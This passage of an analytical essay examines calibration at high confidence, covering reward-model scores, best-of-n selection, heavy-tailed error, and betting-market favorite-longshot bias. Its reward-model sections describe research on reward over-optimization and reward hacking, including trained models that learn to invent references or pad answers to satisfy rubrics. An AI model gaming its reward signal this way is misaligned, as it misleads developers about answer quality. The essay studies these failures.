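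The predictions in this tail depend partly on the choice of formula. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) assumes that each answer has a true value, that each annotator misjudges it by some amount, and that the annotator picks the answer that then seems better. If the difference between the two misjudgments follows a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley-Terry formula. A normal distribution with the same standard deviation gives probabilities within about two percentage points of it at gaps of 1 and 2, so data on close pairs can hardly show which version is right. At a gap of 7, however, the logistic version predicts about 9 disagreements in 10,000 pairs and the normal version about 0.6.

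### The ceiling set by disagreement

If random mistakes flip 5% of preference labels, even a plainly better answer is labeled as preferred only 95% of the time. A model calibrated to those labels should therefore never give a probability above 95%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.9 between the two answers. A gap of 7 corresponds to 99.9%, which means the labels should disagree with the model on about one pair in 1,100, but they would actually disagree on at least 55.

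A Bradley-Terry model can't keep to this ceiling for every pair, because score gaps add up. Suppose answer A is plainly better than B, B is plainly better than C, and 95% of the labels for each of the three pairs favor the better answer. If the model gives 95% to A over B and to B over C, the score gap between A and C is 5.9, which corresponds to a probability of 99.7%. With equal numbers of labels for the three pairs, the best-fitting scores give about 91% to each neighboring pair and 99% to A over C. The model is therefore underconfident at the smaller gaps and overconfident at the largest, even with unlimited data and perfect training.

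Real label errors are probably more common when annotators only slightly prefer one answer. Wang and colleagues argue this, reasoning that it is fairly clear when one answer is much better. They had three to five annotators compare each pair of answers and say whether one was slightly better, better or much better. They don't measure the error rates, but their instructions to annotators are consistent with this argument, reserving "slightly better" for differences that are minor or a matter of personal preference.

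If labels are flipped more often when the preference is slight, the ceiling on how often a model can agree with them depends on the pair. Suppose 9.9% of labels are flipped in the half of the pairs with slight preferences, and 0.1% in the half with strong preferences. The average is 5%, but the ceiling is 90.1% for the first half and 99.9% for the second. A prediction of 99.9% could then be correct for a strong preference, so an average rate of disagreement can't establish that a model is overconfident on the pairs with the largest score gaps. Testing that requires several labels for each of those pairs.

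*Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) criticizes the standard loss for treating all pairs alike, however large the difference in quality. Wang and colleagues multiplied the loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference, which raised accuracy on RewardBench from 91.5% to 92.7%. But this weighting can distort the probabilities. If 95% of annotators call A much better than B and 5% call B slightly better than A, the two preferences get total weights of 2.85 and 0.05, and the best-fitting probability that A is preferred becomes 98.3% instead of 95%.

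Cleaning the data has a similar effect. Wang and colleagues measured agreement between their annotators with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more, and it was only 0.489 in the raw data. They kept the three most similar judgments for each pair, dropped the 10% of pairs where even those differed widely, and excluded the 22% whose average rounded to no preference. Agreement rose to 0.878. The cleaned labels are better for training, but they describe a consensus on the easier pairs. If each annotator has a 95% chance of preferring A, a majority of three prefers A 99.3% of the time. A model calibrated to majority votes would correctly assign A a probability of 99.3%, but someone who read that figure as the chance that the next user prefers A would be overconfident. Relabeling can correct the mislabeled examples in safety test sets discussed earlier, but it can't remove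 sincere disagreement.

### Calibration on held-out preferences

Recent studies mostly report average calibration. *RewardUQ* (2026) trained reward models of several sizes on about 62,000 preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench. The two sizes it examined in detail had ECEs below 0.1. Smaller models were seldom certain, and when they were, they were slightly overconfident. The paper attributes the limited benefit of increasing model size to larger models' greater overconfidence. These results may overstate how well calibrated the method is, because the researchers had first discarded training settings that gave an ECE above 0.05 on validation data.

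*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) tested existing reward models on RewardBench 2, a harder benchmark in which the model must pick the best of four answers. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, and this relationship was among the strongest for safety questions and among the weakest for mathematics. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence is a poorer guide to correctness in mathematics because a small slip can make an answer completely wrong.

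Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) report the most informative result on score gaps in *WildReward*. They trained reward models on 186,000 chatbot responses, using the user's next message as evidence of whether each response was good. The scores run from 1 to 4, so a gap between two scores is not a log-odds value. On the normal-difficulty part of the RM-Bench benchmark, the two versions of the model chose the right answer in 77.0% and 78.4% of pairs. Accuracy was 87% on pairs with a gap above 0.2, which were about half of the total, so it must have been about 67% to 70% on the other half.

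Accuracy kept rising as Peng and colleagues raised the minimum gap, so choices with larger gaps are more reliable. But 87% is far from the tail, and the labels come from a benchmark of factual correctness, not from new human votes. They also report an ECE of 0.028, against 0.088 for ArmoRM, an older reward model. They fitted a conversion from gaps to probabilities on half of the benchmark and measured ECE on the other half, so these figures describe the converted probabilities on pairs similar to those used for the fit.

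*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.052 for its best model and 0.267 for the general-purpose baseline model. It calculates these figures from whether an answer is bad, normal or good, not whether people prefer it to another answer. *InfAlign* (2024) uses "miscalibrated" in another sense, for scores that don't match an answer's rank among other answers to the same prompt.

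Some reward model errors are systematic, which is one reason to expect poor calibration at large score gaps. *CHARM* (2025) compared the win rates implied by a reward model's scores with those expected from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between answers from different language models, and found that the reward model overvalued some models' answers. If a reward model adds 2 points for one model's style, a pair whose true log-odds favor that model's answer by 4.6 gets a score gap of 6.6, and the implied win rate rises from 99% to 99.86%.

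A proper test of reward models' most confident predictions would need more data than the usual benchmarks contain. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs. Even if a reward model were at least 99.9% confident on every pair and always right, the test would be ten pairs short of the 2,995 needed to rule out an error rate of 0.1%.

### What best-of-n sampling selects

In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the application returns the one with the highest score. The returned answer is likely to be better than average, but its score is also likely to be too high.

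Suppose each answer's score is its true quality plus an error, and both are independent draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest of 100 scores is on average about 3.55. Quality and error have the same distribution, so on average each contributes half of that score, or about 1.77.

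| Answers sampled | Average top score | True quality of the top answer | Error in its score | Quality if scores had no error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

Choosing the top-scoring answer works here, since the quality of the chosen answer keeps rising with the number of answers. But its score is, on average, twice its true quality, even though the scoring errors average zero over all answers. With 100 answers, the top-scoring answer is also better than the runner-up only about 60% of the time.

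In this example, answers with a given score have an average quality of half that score, and the same holds for the top answer. Halving every score would therefore give correct expectations without changing which answer ranks first. This works because both distributions are normal.

### When the error has heavy tails

A distribution has heavy tails if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose quality is still standard normal, but the error follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavy tails. The table gives the average quality of answers at each score.

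| Score | Average quality, normal error | Average quality, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.20 |

With heavy-tailed error, average quality peaks at a score of about 3 and then falls back toward the average for all answers. At a score of 10, about 96% of the score is error, because an answer with a quality of 5 is so rare that an extreme error is a much more likely explanation. The heavy tails cause this fall, not the t-distribution's larger variance. If the error were normal with the same variance, average quality would be a quarter of the score, or 2.5 for an answer scoring 10.

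*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of this result. If error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of answers above a minimum score approaches the average for all answers as the minimum rises. If error has a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, average quality keeps increasing instead.

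Kwa and colleagues also examine the usual safeguard in training, a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's answers have moved from the original model's. Under heavy-tailed error, a model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no divergence and still be no better than the original. For example, it could give its usual answers 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise give an answer scored 10,000 points too high, which adds 10 to the average score. This change adds little divergence because, when error is heavy-tailed, such answers are not extremely rare in the original model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They don't claim that training always leads to it, and they note that a reward function with a maximum value or light tails would prevent it.

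Kwa and colleagues' own measurements were reassuring. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open reward models, and 16,000 texts written by a Llama model with one of the two, Starling. Most of the scores looked roughly normal, though Starling's scores for random sequences were ambiguous. A search for text that Starling would overrate found only modest gains. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but both models are small and old, and 16,000 samples are too few to show much about answers that occur once in a million. The theorem that quality rises under light tails also assumes that error and quality are independent, which Kwa and colleagues doubt is true in practice.

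### Over-optimization and the best answers

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied the practical version of this problem in 2022. They used a strong model in place of human judges to track "true" quality while optimizing against a weaker reward model. According to Kwa and colleagues, true performance began to fall once the trained model had moved too far from the original. This pattern became known as reward over-optimization.

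*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces reward over-optimization to the reward model's mistakes about the best answers. The paper assumes that training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(score/β), where a smaller β means stronger optimization. It ranks the original model's answers from 0 to 1 by true quality and lets the reward model get part of the order wrong. At β = 0.1, answers with scores in the top tenth receive 63% of the trained model's probability, and those in the bottom half receive less than 1%.

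Their formula shows that misranking the better answers does much more harm than misranking the worse ones. With a perfect reward model at that setting, the trained model's answers beat 90% of the original's on average. That falls only to 89.8% if the reward model reverses the order of the worse half of the answers, but to 60% if it reverses the better half. Both reversals misorder the same number of pairs, so the two flawed reward models would have the same accuracy on random pairs.

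Zhang and colleagues then measured accuracy at the top for rubric rewards, which another language model calculates by checking an answer against a list of weighted criteria. They used 1,000 prompts and treated GPT-4.1's preferences as correct. The initial rubrics matched those preferences on 66.2% of pairs of answers from a weak model, but on only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger model. The researchers counted ties as wrong, and two good answers often meet the same criteria, so 40.3% doesn't mean the rubrics did worse than guessing. Rubrics rewritten to separate pairs of excellent answers reached 49.2% on the stronger model's pairs. In longer training runs, models trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly, while the best rewritten rubrics delayed the decline.

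These figures don't transfer directly to Bradley-Terry scores, and a rubric score is not a probability. But over-optimization is still a problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classified 12,956 rubric criteria and found that 90.2% of their weight rewards an answer for containing something. After training, answers met 42.5% of these criteria, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the criteria about things to avoid, down from 51.6%. Answers also became longer and made more incorrect claims. The paper describes this evidence as correlational. *Eat Your Precision* (October 2026) reported almost the same pattern for training on rubrics from the RubricHub collection, along with significantly lower win rates for models trained on the standard reward.

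### Miscalibration and selection are separate failures

A reward model is miscalibrated if it assigns 99.9% probability to preferences that people agree with 95% of the time, and testing it on a large enough sample of ordinary held-out pairs will reveal the error. Even if a reward model passes that test, its scores can be misleading when they are used to select the top-scoring answers.

Suppose a reward model gives the higher-scoring answer a 99% probability of being preferred in each of 10,000 held-out pairs, and people disagree in 100 of them, so the model is calibrated on these pairs. In 60 of the pairs, the higher-scoring answer contains invented references that the reward model scores as good evidence, and people reject 50 of those answers. The other 50 disagreements are spread over the remaining 9,940 pairs. A developer then trains a language model on these scores, and it learns to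 invent references. If such answers come to make up 20% of the higher-scoring answers in pairs predicted at 99%, people will disagree with 17% of those predictions, even though the reward model is unchanged and still calibrated on the original pairs.

Whether the first failure matters depends on how the reward model is used. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order, because any transformation that keeps the order also keeps the best answer. This is correct for best-of-n sampling, but in training with a KL penalty, the size of the gaps between scores matters too. Doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving the penalty coefficient β, which a developer can undo by doubling β, whereas stretching only the top scores pushes the model harder toward those answers.

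Correcting the probabilities doesn't fix the second failure. A developer could collect new labels and lower the 99% predictions to 83%, but the correction would apply equally to honest answers and those with invented references, so the same answers would still score highest. The reward model has to learn to tell the two apart, which requires human judgments of the answers that now score highest. Some developers collect new preferences during training for this reason, though Zhang and colleagues describe the practice as costly and slow.

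## How betting markets misprice near-certain outcomes

Betting markets produce far more near-certain predictions with known outcomes than safety researchers have. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) counted 58.7 million purchases on Polymarket, an online prediction market, at 90 cents or more on the dollar. The purchases covered 442,723 questions, all with known answers by March 2026, whereas Hu's moderation benchmark has 1,398 items. The outcomes are also easier to check than most safety labels, since people seldom dispute who won an election or a game.

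Researchers have long observed a favorite-longshot bias in betting, meaning that bets on unlikely outcomes return less than bets on likely ones. In its classic form, this bias makes a market underconfident about favorites, so outcomes priced at 95% happen more than 95% of the time. The error is small, and in markets on some subjects it disappears or reverses. Guard models, in contrast, mostly err toward overconfidence.

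### Reading a price as a probability

A prediction-market contract pays $1 if a stated outcome occurs and nothing otherwise. Someone who pays 95 cents gains 5 cents if the outcome occurs and loses 95 cents if it doesn't, and so breaks even if it occurs 95% of the time. That is why people read the price as a probability of 95%. If contracts bought at price p earn an average return of r, the share of them that win is

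win rate = p × (1 + r)

A positive return therefore means that the price was too low and the market underconfident, while a negative return means that it was overconfident.

Fees slightly raise the win rate a trader needs to break even. In *Makers or Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) studied Kalshi, the first federally licensed prediction market in the United States. On Kalshi, one trader posts an offer and another accepts it. Until April 2025, the exchange charged only the trader who accepted, and the fee per contract was 0.07 × p × (1 − p) dollars, where p is the contract's price in dollars. For a contract bought at 95 cents, the fee was a third of a cent, so that trader had to win 95.3% of the time to break even.

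A long wait for settlement can also lower prices. A buyer whose money will be locked up for a year may pay only 95 cents for a contract that is 97% likely to win. In 2013, Lionel Page and Robert Clemen found that prices on InTrade, an earlier market, were too low for favorites long before settlement but not shortly before it, and they showed that this kind of discounting could explain the difference.

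A price also doesn't reveal what traders believe on average. In a simple model by the economist Charles Manski, where traders stake all their money, a price of p is compatible with an average belief anywhere from p² to 2p − p². At 95 cents, that range is 90.3% to 99.8%. Calibration avoids this problem because it compares prices with outcomes.

The size of the price steps is a bigger limitation for probabilities above 99%. Kalshi's prices are whole numbers of cents from 1 to 99, so traders can't bet at 99.9%. Researchers can therefore use its record to check calibration at 99%, but not at 99.9% or 99.99%.

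### From the racetrack to Polymarket

Richard Griffith described the favorite-longshot bias among American horse-race bettors in 1949. Richard Thaler and William Ziemba reviewed the evidence from racetracks and lotteries in 1988, and Erik Snowberg and Justin Wolfers were still investigating the cause in 2010.

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe looked for the same pattern in 588 million Polymarket trades made by 2.48 million accounts between November 2022 and March 2026. For each trade, they calculated what the buyer would have earned by holding the contract until settlement. They classified purchases below 10 cents as longshots and purchases at 90 cents or more as favorites.

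Polymarket groups related contracts into events. The 2024 presidential election, for example, was one event with a separate contract for each candidate. The researchers could therefore average the returns in three ways, giving equal weight to each dollar, contract or event.

| Equal weight for each | Return on longshots (95% interval) | Return on favorites (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar | −19.35% (−46.99% to 8.30%) | 0.83% (0.60% to 1.07%) |
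| Contract | −6.30% (−8.38% to −4.22%) | 0.28% (0.24% to 0.31%) |
| Event | 4.09% (1.29% to 6.90%) | 0.39% (0.35% to 0.44%) |

Favorites earned a small profit under all three methods. Longshots lost money by contract and made money by event. Their largest loss was by dollars, but its interval is so wide that it includes zero.

### Why longshots lose by contract and gain by event

The same bets can show an average loss or an average gain, depending on how the returns are weighted. Suppose one event has nine contracts whose longshots each return −20%, and another has a single contract whose longshots return 40%. The average return is −14% over the ten contracts but 10% over the two events. If the first event attracts 95% of the money, the return per dollar is −17%.

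The results on Polymarket were similar. Weighting each event equally, rather than each contract, raised the longshot return by about 10 percentage points, because events with many contracts tended to have lower longshot returns. Weighting each dollar equally, rather than each event, lowered it by 23 points, because the events that attracted the most longshot money also had lower returns. The weighting of contracts within an event made almost no difference.

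The average gain per event comes from the 9% of events with two to five contracts, where longshots gained 47%. This group adds 4.5 points to the average over all events, which would be about −0.4% without it. About 80% of events had only one contract, and their longshots lost 2.3%. Less than 1% of events had 26 or more contracts, but these events accounted for 15% of all contracts, and their longshots lost 34% on average.

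The intervals in the first two rows of the table account for the tendency of contracts in the same event to win or lose together. This adjustment widens an interval but doesn't change the average. An analyst still has to decide whether an election with 30 contracts should count once or 30 times, just as someone testing a guard has to decide how to count the variants of one attack.

### The size of the error for favorites

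A contract that costs 95 cents and returns 0.83% on average wins 0.95 × 1.0083 = 95.8% of the time. It fails 4.2% of the time, while its price implies 5%, so the price understates its chance of winning by 0.18 in log-odds. The general-purpose models that Hu tested as moderators were overconfident by 1.7 in log-odds, failing 26% of the time where their average confidence implied 6%.

The 0.83% is an average over all purchases at 90 cents or more, and purchases at 99 cents can't earn much more than 1% even if they always win. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe left out purchases at 99 cents and above, the return rose to 1.73% weighted by dollars but fell to 0.19% weighted by contract. At a price of 95 cents, those returns correspond to failure rates of 3.4% and 4.8%. Both are below the 5% implied by the price, so the price overstates the risk of failure under either weighting.

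The researchers also compared prices with outcomes in one-cent steps near the top of the scale, giving each contract equal weight. In every step from 95 cents up, contracts won more often than their prices implied, by between 0.11 and 1.14 percentage points. The top step runs from 99 cents to a dollar, so it combines contracts priced at 99% with contracts priced at 99.9%. An error of 0.11 points would lower the failure rate only slightly at 99 cents, from 1% to 0.89%, but would cut it by more than half at 99.8 cents, from 0.2% to 0.09%. The published figures don't separate these cases, although Polymarket's data are large enough to do so.

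For longshots, a percentage return can make a small error in probability look large. The average longshot cost 1.17 cents and won about 0.94% of the time, so an error of 0.23 percentage points became a loss of 19%. Averaged by contract, longshots lost 6.30% even though they won 0.24 percentage points more often than their prices implied. The cheapest contracts cause this, because dividing by a price of a cent or less turns a slight shortfall in wins into a large percentage loss. The error in probability is the more useful figure for comparison with a classifier.

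Polymarket's largest errors were in the middle of the price range, not near 0 or 100 cents. Contracts bought at 35 to 40 cents won 5.9 percentage points less often than their prices implied, and those bought at 60 to 65 cents won 7.3 percentage points more often.

### The same pattern on Kalshi

Bürgi and colleagues collected 313,972 Kalshi prices from 2021 to April 2025. For each contract they took the last price before closing and earlier prices at 24-hour intervals, up to ten days back. About two thirds of the prices were at most 10 cents or at least 90 cents. The prices came from 46,282 contracts in 12,403 events. There are far fewer separate outcomes than prices because each trade has two sides and many contracts appear on several days.

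Buyers of contracts costing 10 cents or less lost more than 60% of their money on average, while buyers of contracts above 50 cents made small profits. The average return on all contracts was −20% before fees, even though traders as a group can't lose money before fees. The average gives a 1-cent contract the same weight as a 99-cent contract, and cheap contracts had by far the largest percentage losses.

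Bürgi and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the errors in the prices of "Yes" contracts, which pay if the outcome occurs. With the price P in cents, the line is

win rate in % − P = −1.736 + 0.034 × P

At 95 cents, this line gives a win rate of 96.5%, so bets lose 3.5% of the time instead of 5%. At 99 cents it gives 100.6%, which is impossible, so the line can't hold at the most extreme prices.

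The bias may be fading. At 95 cents, the line for 2024 gives a win rate of 97.8%, and the line for 2025 gives 95.1%. But the 2025 data cover only four months, and the slope is imprecise. The improvement also applies to only one side of the market. The 2025 line still gives a win rate of 96.7% for a "No" contract at 95 cents, which is the other side of a "Yes" contract at 5 cents.

Heavy trading doesn't remove the bias. When the researchers sorted Kalshi contracts into fifths by trading volume, the bias appeared in every fifth. On Polymarket it was strongest where earlier trading had been heaviest, with longshots losing 28.7% per dollar and favorites earning 1.3%. Experienced traders on Polymarket also lost money on longshots. The most experienced fifth of accounts lost 21.6%, compared with 38.3% for the least experienced fifth. Accounts that most habitually bought longshots lost 22.0% on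 them, close to the 20.3% that other accounts lost.

Whether traders posted or accepted an offer affected their returns on favorites more than the bias did. By contract, Polymarket buyers who posted their own offers earned 0.64% on favorites, while those who accepted a seller's price lost 0.46%. At a price of 95 cents, these returns correspond to favorites losing 4.4% and 5.4% of the time. A one-cent gap between the price buyers offer and the price sellers ask can therefore determine whether favorites look underpriced or overpriced.

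### Where prices are too timid and where they are too extreme

The overall figures combine very different subjects. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found the classic favorite-longshot bias most clearly in politics and cryptocurrency, where bets on longshots lost money and bets on favorites made money, whether measured by contract or by dollars.

| Subject | Favorites, by contract | Favorites, by dollars | Longshots, by contract | Longshots, by dollars |
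|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.04% | 1.42% | −16.3% | −46.2% |
| Crypto | 0.64% | 0.54% | −14.8% | −12.6% |
| Culture | 0.74% | 0.83% | −26.5% | −18.8% |
| Tech | 0.82% | 0.85% | −20.7% | −18.9% |
| Finance | 0.09% | 1.83% | −2.6% | −72.4% |
| Weather | 0.50% | 0.03% | −25.2% | 24.7% |
| Sports | −0.23% | 0.14% | 2.4% | 18.1% |

Sports is the main exception. Averaged by contract, bets on sports favorites lost 0.23%, with an interval that excludes zero. At that rate, a sports contract priced at 95 cents would fail about 5.2% of the time. Sports also has more contracts than any other subject, which lowers the overall by-contract return on favorites.

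Time before settlement matters as well. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket to fit the equation

log-odds of winning = a + b × log-odds of the price

separately for each subject and length of time. The slope b is 1 when prices are spread out correctly. A slope above 1 means that prices are too timid, or too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme. The table shows some of the slopes for Kalshi.

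| Subject | Last hour | 12 to 24 hours before | 2 days to a week before | Over a month before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

If a is zero, a 90-cent contract wins 98.2% of the time with the slope of 1.83 for politics, but only 82.0% of the time with the slope of 0.69 for weather in the last hour. Weather and entertainment contracts close to settlement are overconfident, as most guard models are, while political contracts are underconfident at almost every stage. Political prices were also underconfident on Polymarket, though less so, with an average slope of 1.31 against 1.64 on Kalshi.

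Bürgi and colleagues got a different result for politics on Kalshi. Their estimate of the bias was smaller than in most other subjects and too imprecise to distinguish from zero. They counted each contract once a day, whereas Le counted every trade, which gives the busiest contracts much more weight. Le's data also ran eight months longer. The strong underconfidence Le found in politics may therefore come mainly from a few heavily traded contests.

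Le used only prices between 5 and 95 cents. Extending the slope of 1.83 to a political contract at 99 cents would give a win rate of 99.98%, but the data don't support that extrapolation.

Qiu and Qiu (2026) examined overconfidence about the weather more closely in *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, using bets on the day's highest temperature in ten cities. Each contract covered a narrow range of temperatures. Six hours before the hottest part of the day, contracts priced between 75 and 95 cents won about 10 percentage points less often than their prices implied. The error for longshots had the opposite timing. Two days ahead it was about 1 percentage point, and it faded as the day approached.

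In July 2026, a trader who bet against those favorites during the last twelve hours would have made 51% after fees. The interval is wide, from 2% to 103%, because the test had only 184 trades. The calculation also ignores the gap between buying and selling prices. The mispricing didn't show up in average scores, which improved steadily as the peak approached because most contracts had low or middling prices that were nearly right.

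Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found no overpricing of weather favorites at 90 cents or more. Both results may be correct, since Qiu and Qiu studied a lower price range and only the hours before the peak.

In sports, prices can be too moderate at the very end. Across 23 million Kalshi trades on the winners of major-league games, prices matched results in the middle of a contract's life but not in the last ten minutes before settlement. In those minutes, a plot of win rates against prices looked more like a step than a diagonal, as happens when the likelier side wins much more often than its price implies. Page had found a similar pattern on InTrade, where losing teams' prices were too high in the last 15 minutes of a game.

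On Kalshi, a bet that several teams would all win cost more than the product of the prices for each team to win, and the markup grew with the number of teams. The markup appeared even when the individual prices were almost perfectly calibrated, so good calibration on single outcomes doesn't guarantee good calibration on combinations.

### The upset in Wisconsin

On August 11, 2026, David Crowley won Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor by less than half a percentage point. *Prediction markets’ reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that Polymarket and Kalshi had both given his rival, Francesca Hong, a roughly 95% chance of winning. Polymarket deleted a post that had put her chance at 96%.

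That year, Kalshi and Polymarket also gave Spencer Pratt about a 75% chance of advancing from the primary for mayor of Los Angeles, but he came third. NOTUS's *Political Operatives Warn Campaigns* reports that Kalshi gave Angie Nixon a single-digit chance in Florida's Democratic Senate primary, which she won easily. In Michigan, Polymarket put Abdul El-Sayed's chance above 98% the day before he won by less than a point, a narrow margin that suggests 98% was too high.

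Critics drew different lessons. The election forecaster Nate Silver wrote that people should stop treating betting markets "as magic" and that the markets are not a good substitute for polls. He was objecting to how people use the prices, and his objection doesn't depend on whether favorites are overpriced. Eddie Vale, a consultant who works with Crowley's campaign, told NOTUS that traders simply react to news and new polls.

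Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, replied that a 95% chance for Hong still left the underdog about one chance in 20. His co-founder Luana Lopes Lara said "5% is not 0%." Mansour's arithmetic is right, but he could give the same reply after any upset. Kalshi also cited a Washington Post analysis of 2,000 markets on primary elections, in which candidates given a 75% chance won about 75% of the time. Because that figure covers only 75% forecasts, it is weak evidence about the accuracy of 95% forecasts.

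The polls were also wrong. Talking Points Memo's *‘Prediction’ Markets Get Trounced in Hong’s Defeat* (2026) reports that every recent poll had Hong at least 20 points ahead. Markets that rely on the same polls can be wrong together, so several upsets in one season may not all be independent failures.

A single upset is weak evidence that a market overprices favorites. If favorites priced at 95 cents won only 90% of the time, an upset would be twice as likely as in a calibrated market, so seeing one favors overpricing by 2 to 1. About 13 wins by other favorites at that price would cancel out this evidence, and those wins rarely make the news. Even a calibrated market has a 92% chance of at least one upset in 50 independent contests with 95% favorites.

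The larger record for politics shows the opposite. On Polymarket, political favorites earned 1.04% by contract and 1.42% by dollars. At a price of 95 cents, those returns mean failure rates of 4.0% and 3.7%, below the 5% that the price implies. The data end in March 2026, before the primaries, so they don't rule out a later change. A New York Times analysis quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) found that markets did no better than election forecasts for most of the midterm campaign, but did better as Election Day approached and the polls became stale. The analysis compared overall accuracy, so it doesn't show whether near-certain favorites were overpriced.

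Settling the question for 2026 would require counting every contest with a favorite priced near 95 cents. At the 5% significance level and 80% power used earlier, it would take roughly 150 independent contests to distinguish a failure rate of 10% from one of 5%. Distinguishing 4.2%, the rate implied by the usual bias on Polymarket, from 5% would take more than 4,000.

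## Explanations of the betting bias and which could apply to classifiers

Economists have proposed at least seven explanations for the favorite-longshot bias. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2008) survey them in *The Favorite-Longshot Bias* and note that they are hard to tell apart because they all predict much the same prices. The cause still matters when drawing lessons about classifiers from betting markets, because there is no reason to expect a classifier to show a bias that comes from a taste for gambling or from the cost of money. These economists didn't write about classifiers, so any counterpart in a classifier is an inference.

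### A liking for risk

Martin Weitzman proposed in 1965 that bettors judge the chances correctly but enjoy risk. If they are equally willing to bet on horse A and horse B, then

p(A) × U(odds of A) = p(B) × U(odds of B)

where p is the chance of winning and U is the value a bettor places on winning at those odds. If U rises faster than the payout, bettors accept a lower average return on longshots. American bets at odds of 100/1 or longer lost about 61% of the money staked between 1992 and 2001. A bettor who knowingly accepts that loss at 100/1 must value a payout of 101 times the stake as if it were about 259 times the stake.

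Later variants replace risk with a liking for small chances of a large prize, or with the bragging rights from picking an unlikely winner. As explanations of prices, they differ from the original theory only in the shape of U.

A classifier has no preference for risk, but its training loss can reflect its developer's preferences. Suppose a developer who worries about missing harmful messages gives each harmful example ten times the weight of a harmless one. The loss is then lowest when the predicted odds of harm are ten times the true odds, so a message with a 0.1% chance of being harmful gets a score of about 1%. The score mixes a probability with a preference, as a betting price does when bettors like risk. However, the developer knows the weight and can correct the score by dividing the predicted odds by ten.

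### Misjudged probabilities

When Griffith first described the bias, he suggested that bettors overestimate small chances and underestimate large ones. Drazen Prelec's formula from 1998 is a common way to describe this:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^a)

Here p is the true probability and w(p) is the probability people act on. When the exponent a is 1, w(p) equals p. A lower exponent makes w(p) less extreme than p. The table uses an exponent of 0.9.

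| True probability | Probability people act on |
|---|---|
| 99.99% | 99.97% |
| 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 99% | 98.4% |
| 1% | 1.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.34% |

At 99%, the distortion raises the perceived risk of failure from 1% to 1.6%. At 99.99%, the perceived risk is 2.5 times the true one. Near certainty, the formula is nearly equivalent to multiplying the log-odds by the exponent.

Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, found that Prelec's formula with an exponent of 0.928 fits American racetrack odds closely. For Kalshi, Bürgi and colleagues used a different formula, which moves the average belief a fixed fraction of the way from the truth toward 50%. Only fractions between 0.06 and 0.12 fitted the returns well. They call this a modest bias, but with a fraction of 0.09, people would on average give a 99% event only a 94.6% chance. Prelec's formula with the racetrack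 exponent gives 98.6%. Two formulas can therefore both describe the bias reasonably well but give very different results for near-certain events.

Some evidence counts against explaining the bias as a general human tendency to misjudge odds. Kelly Busche and Christopher Hall found no bias in 2,653 Hong Kong races, and Busche later confirmed this with more races there and in Japan, although bettors there presumably have the same psychology as bettors elsewhere. The classic pattern is also missing from sports contracts on Polymarket.

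Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also object that theories of misjudgment make their strongest predictions about very small and very large probabilities, where Polymarket's errors, in percentage points, are smallest. This doesn't count much against the theories, because the errors in Prelec's formula also shrink to zero at both ends. The size of the errors is a stronger objection. With an exponent of 0.9, the formula predicts that contracts priced at 5 to 9 cents will win 1.6 to 2 percentage points less often than their prices imply. On Polymarket, the error below 10 cents was never more than 0.53 points, and it changed sign from one price to the next. At 60 to 65 cents, the measured error was about three times what the formula predicts.

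Misjudgment is the explanation with the clearest counterpart in a classifier. Prelec's formula changes probabilities but keeps their order. A guard's scores could be distorted in the same way, except that overconfidence requires an exponent above 1. A guard that scores cases at 99.9% when it is right 99% of the time has an exponent of 1.5 at that point. Applying the formula again with the exponent 1/1.5 turns 99.9% back into 99%. Recalibration makes the same kind of correction with a curve fitted to labeled cases.

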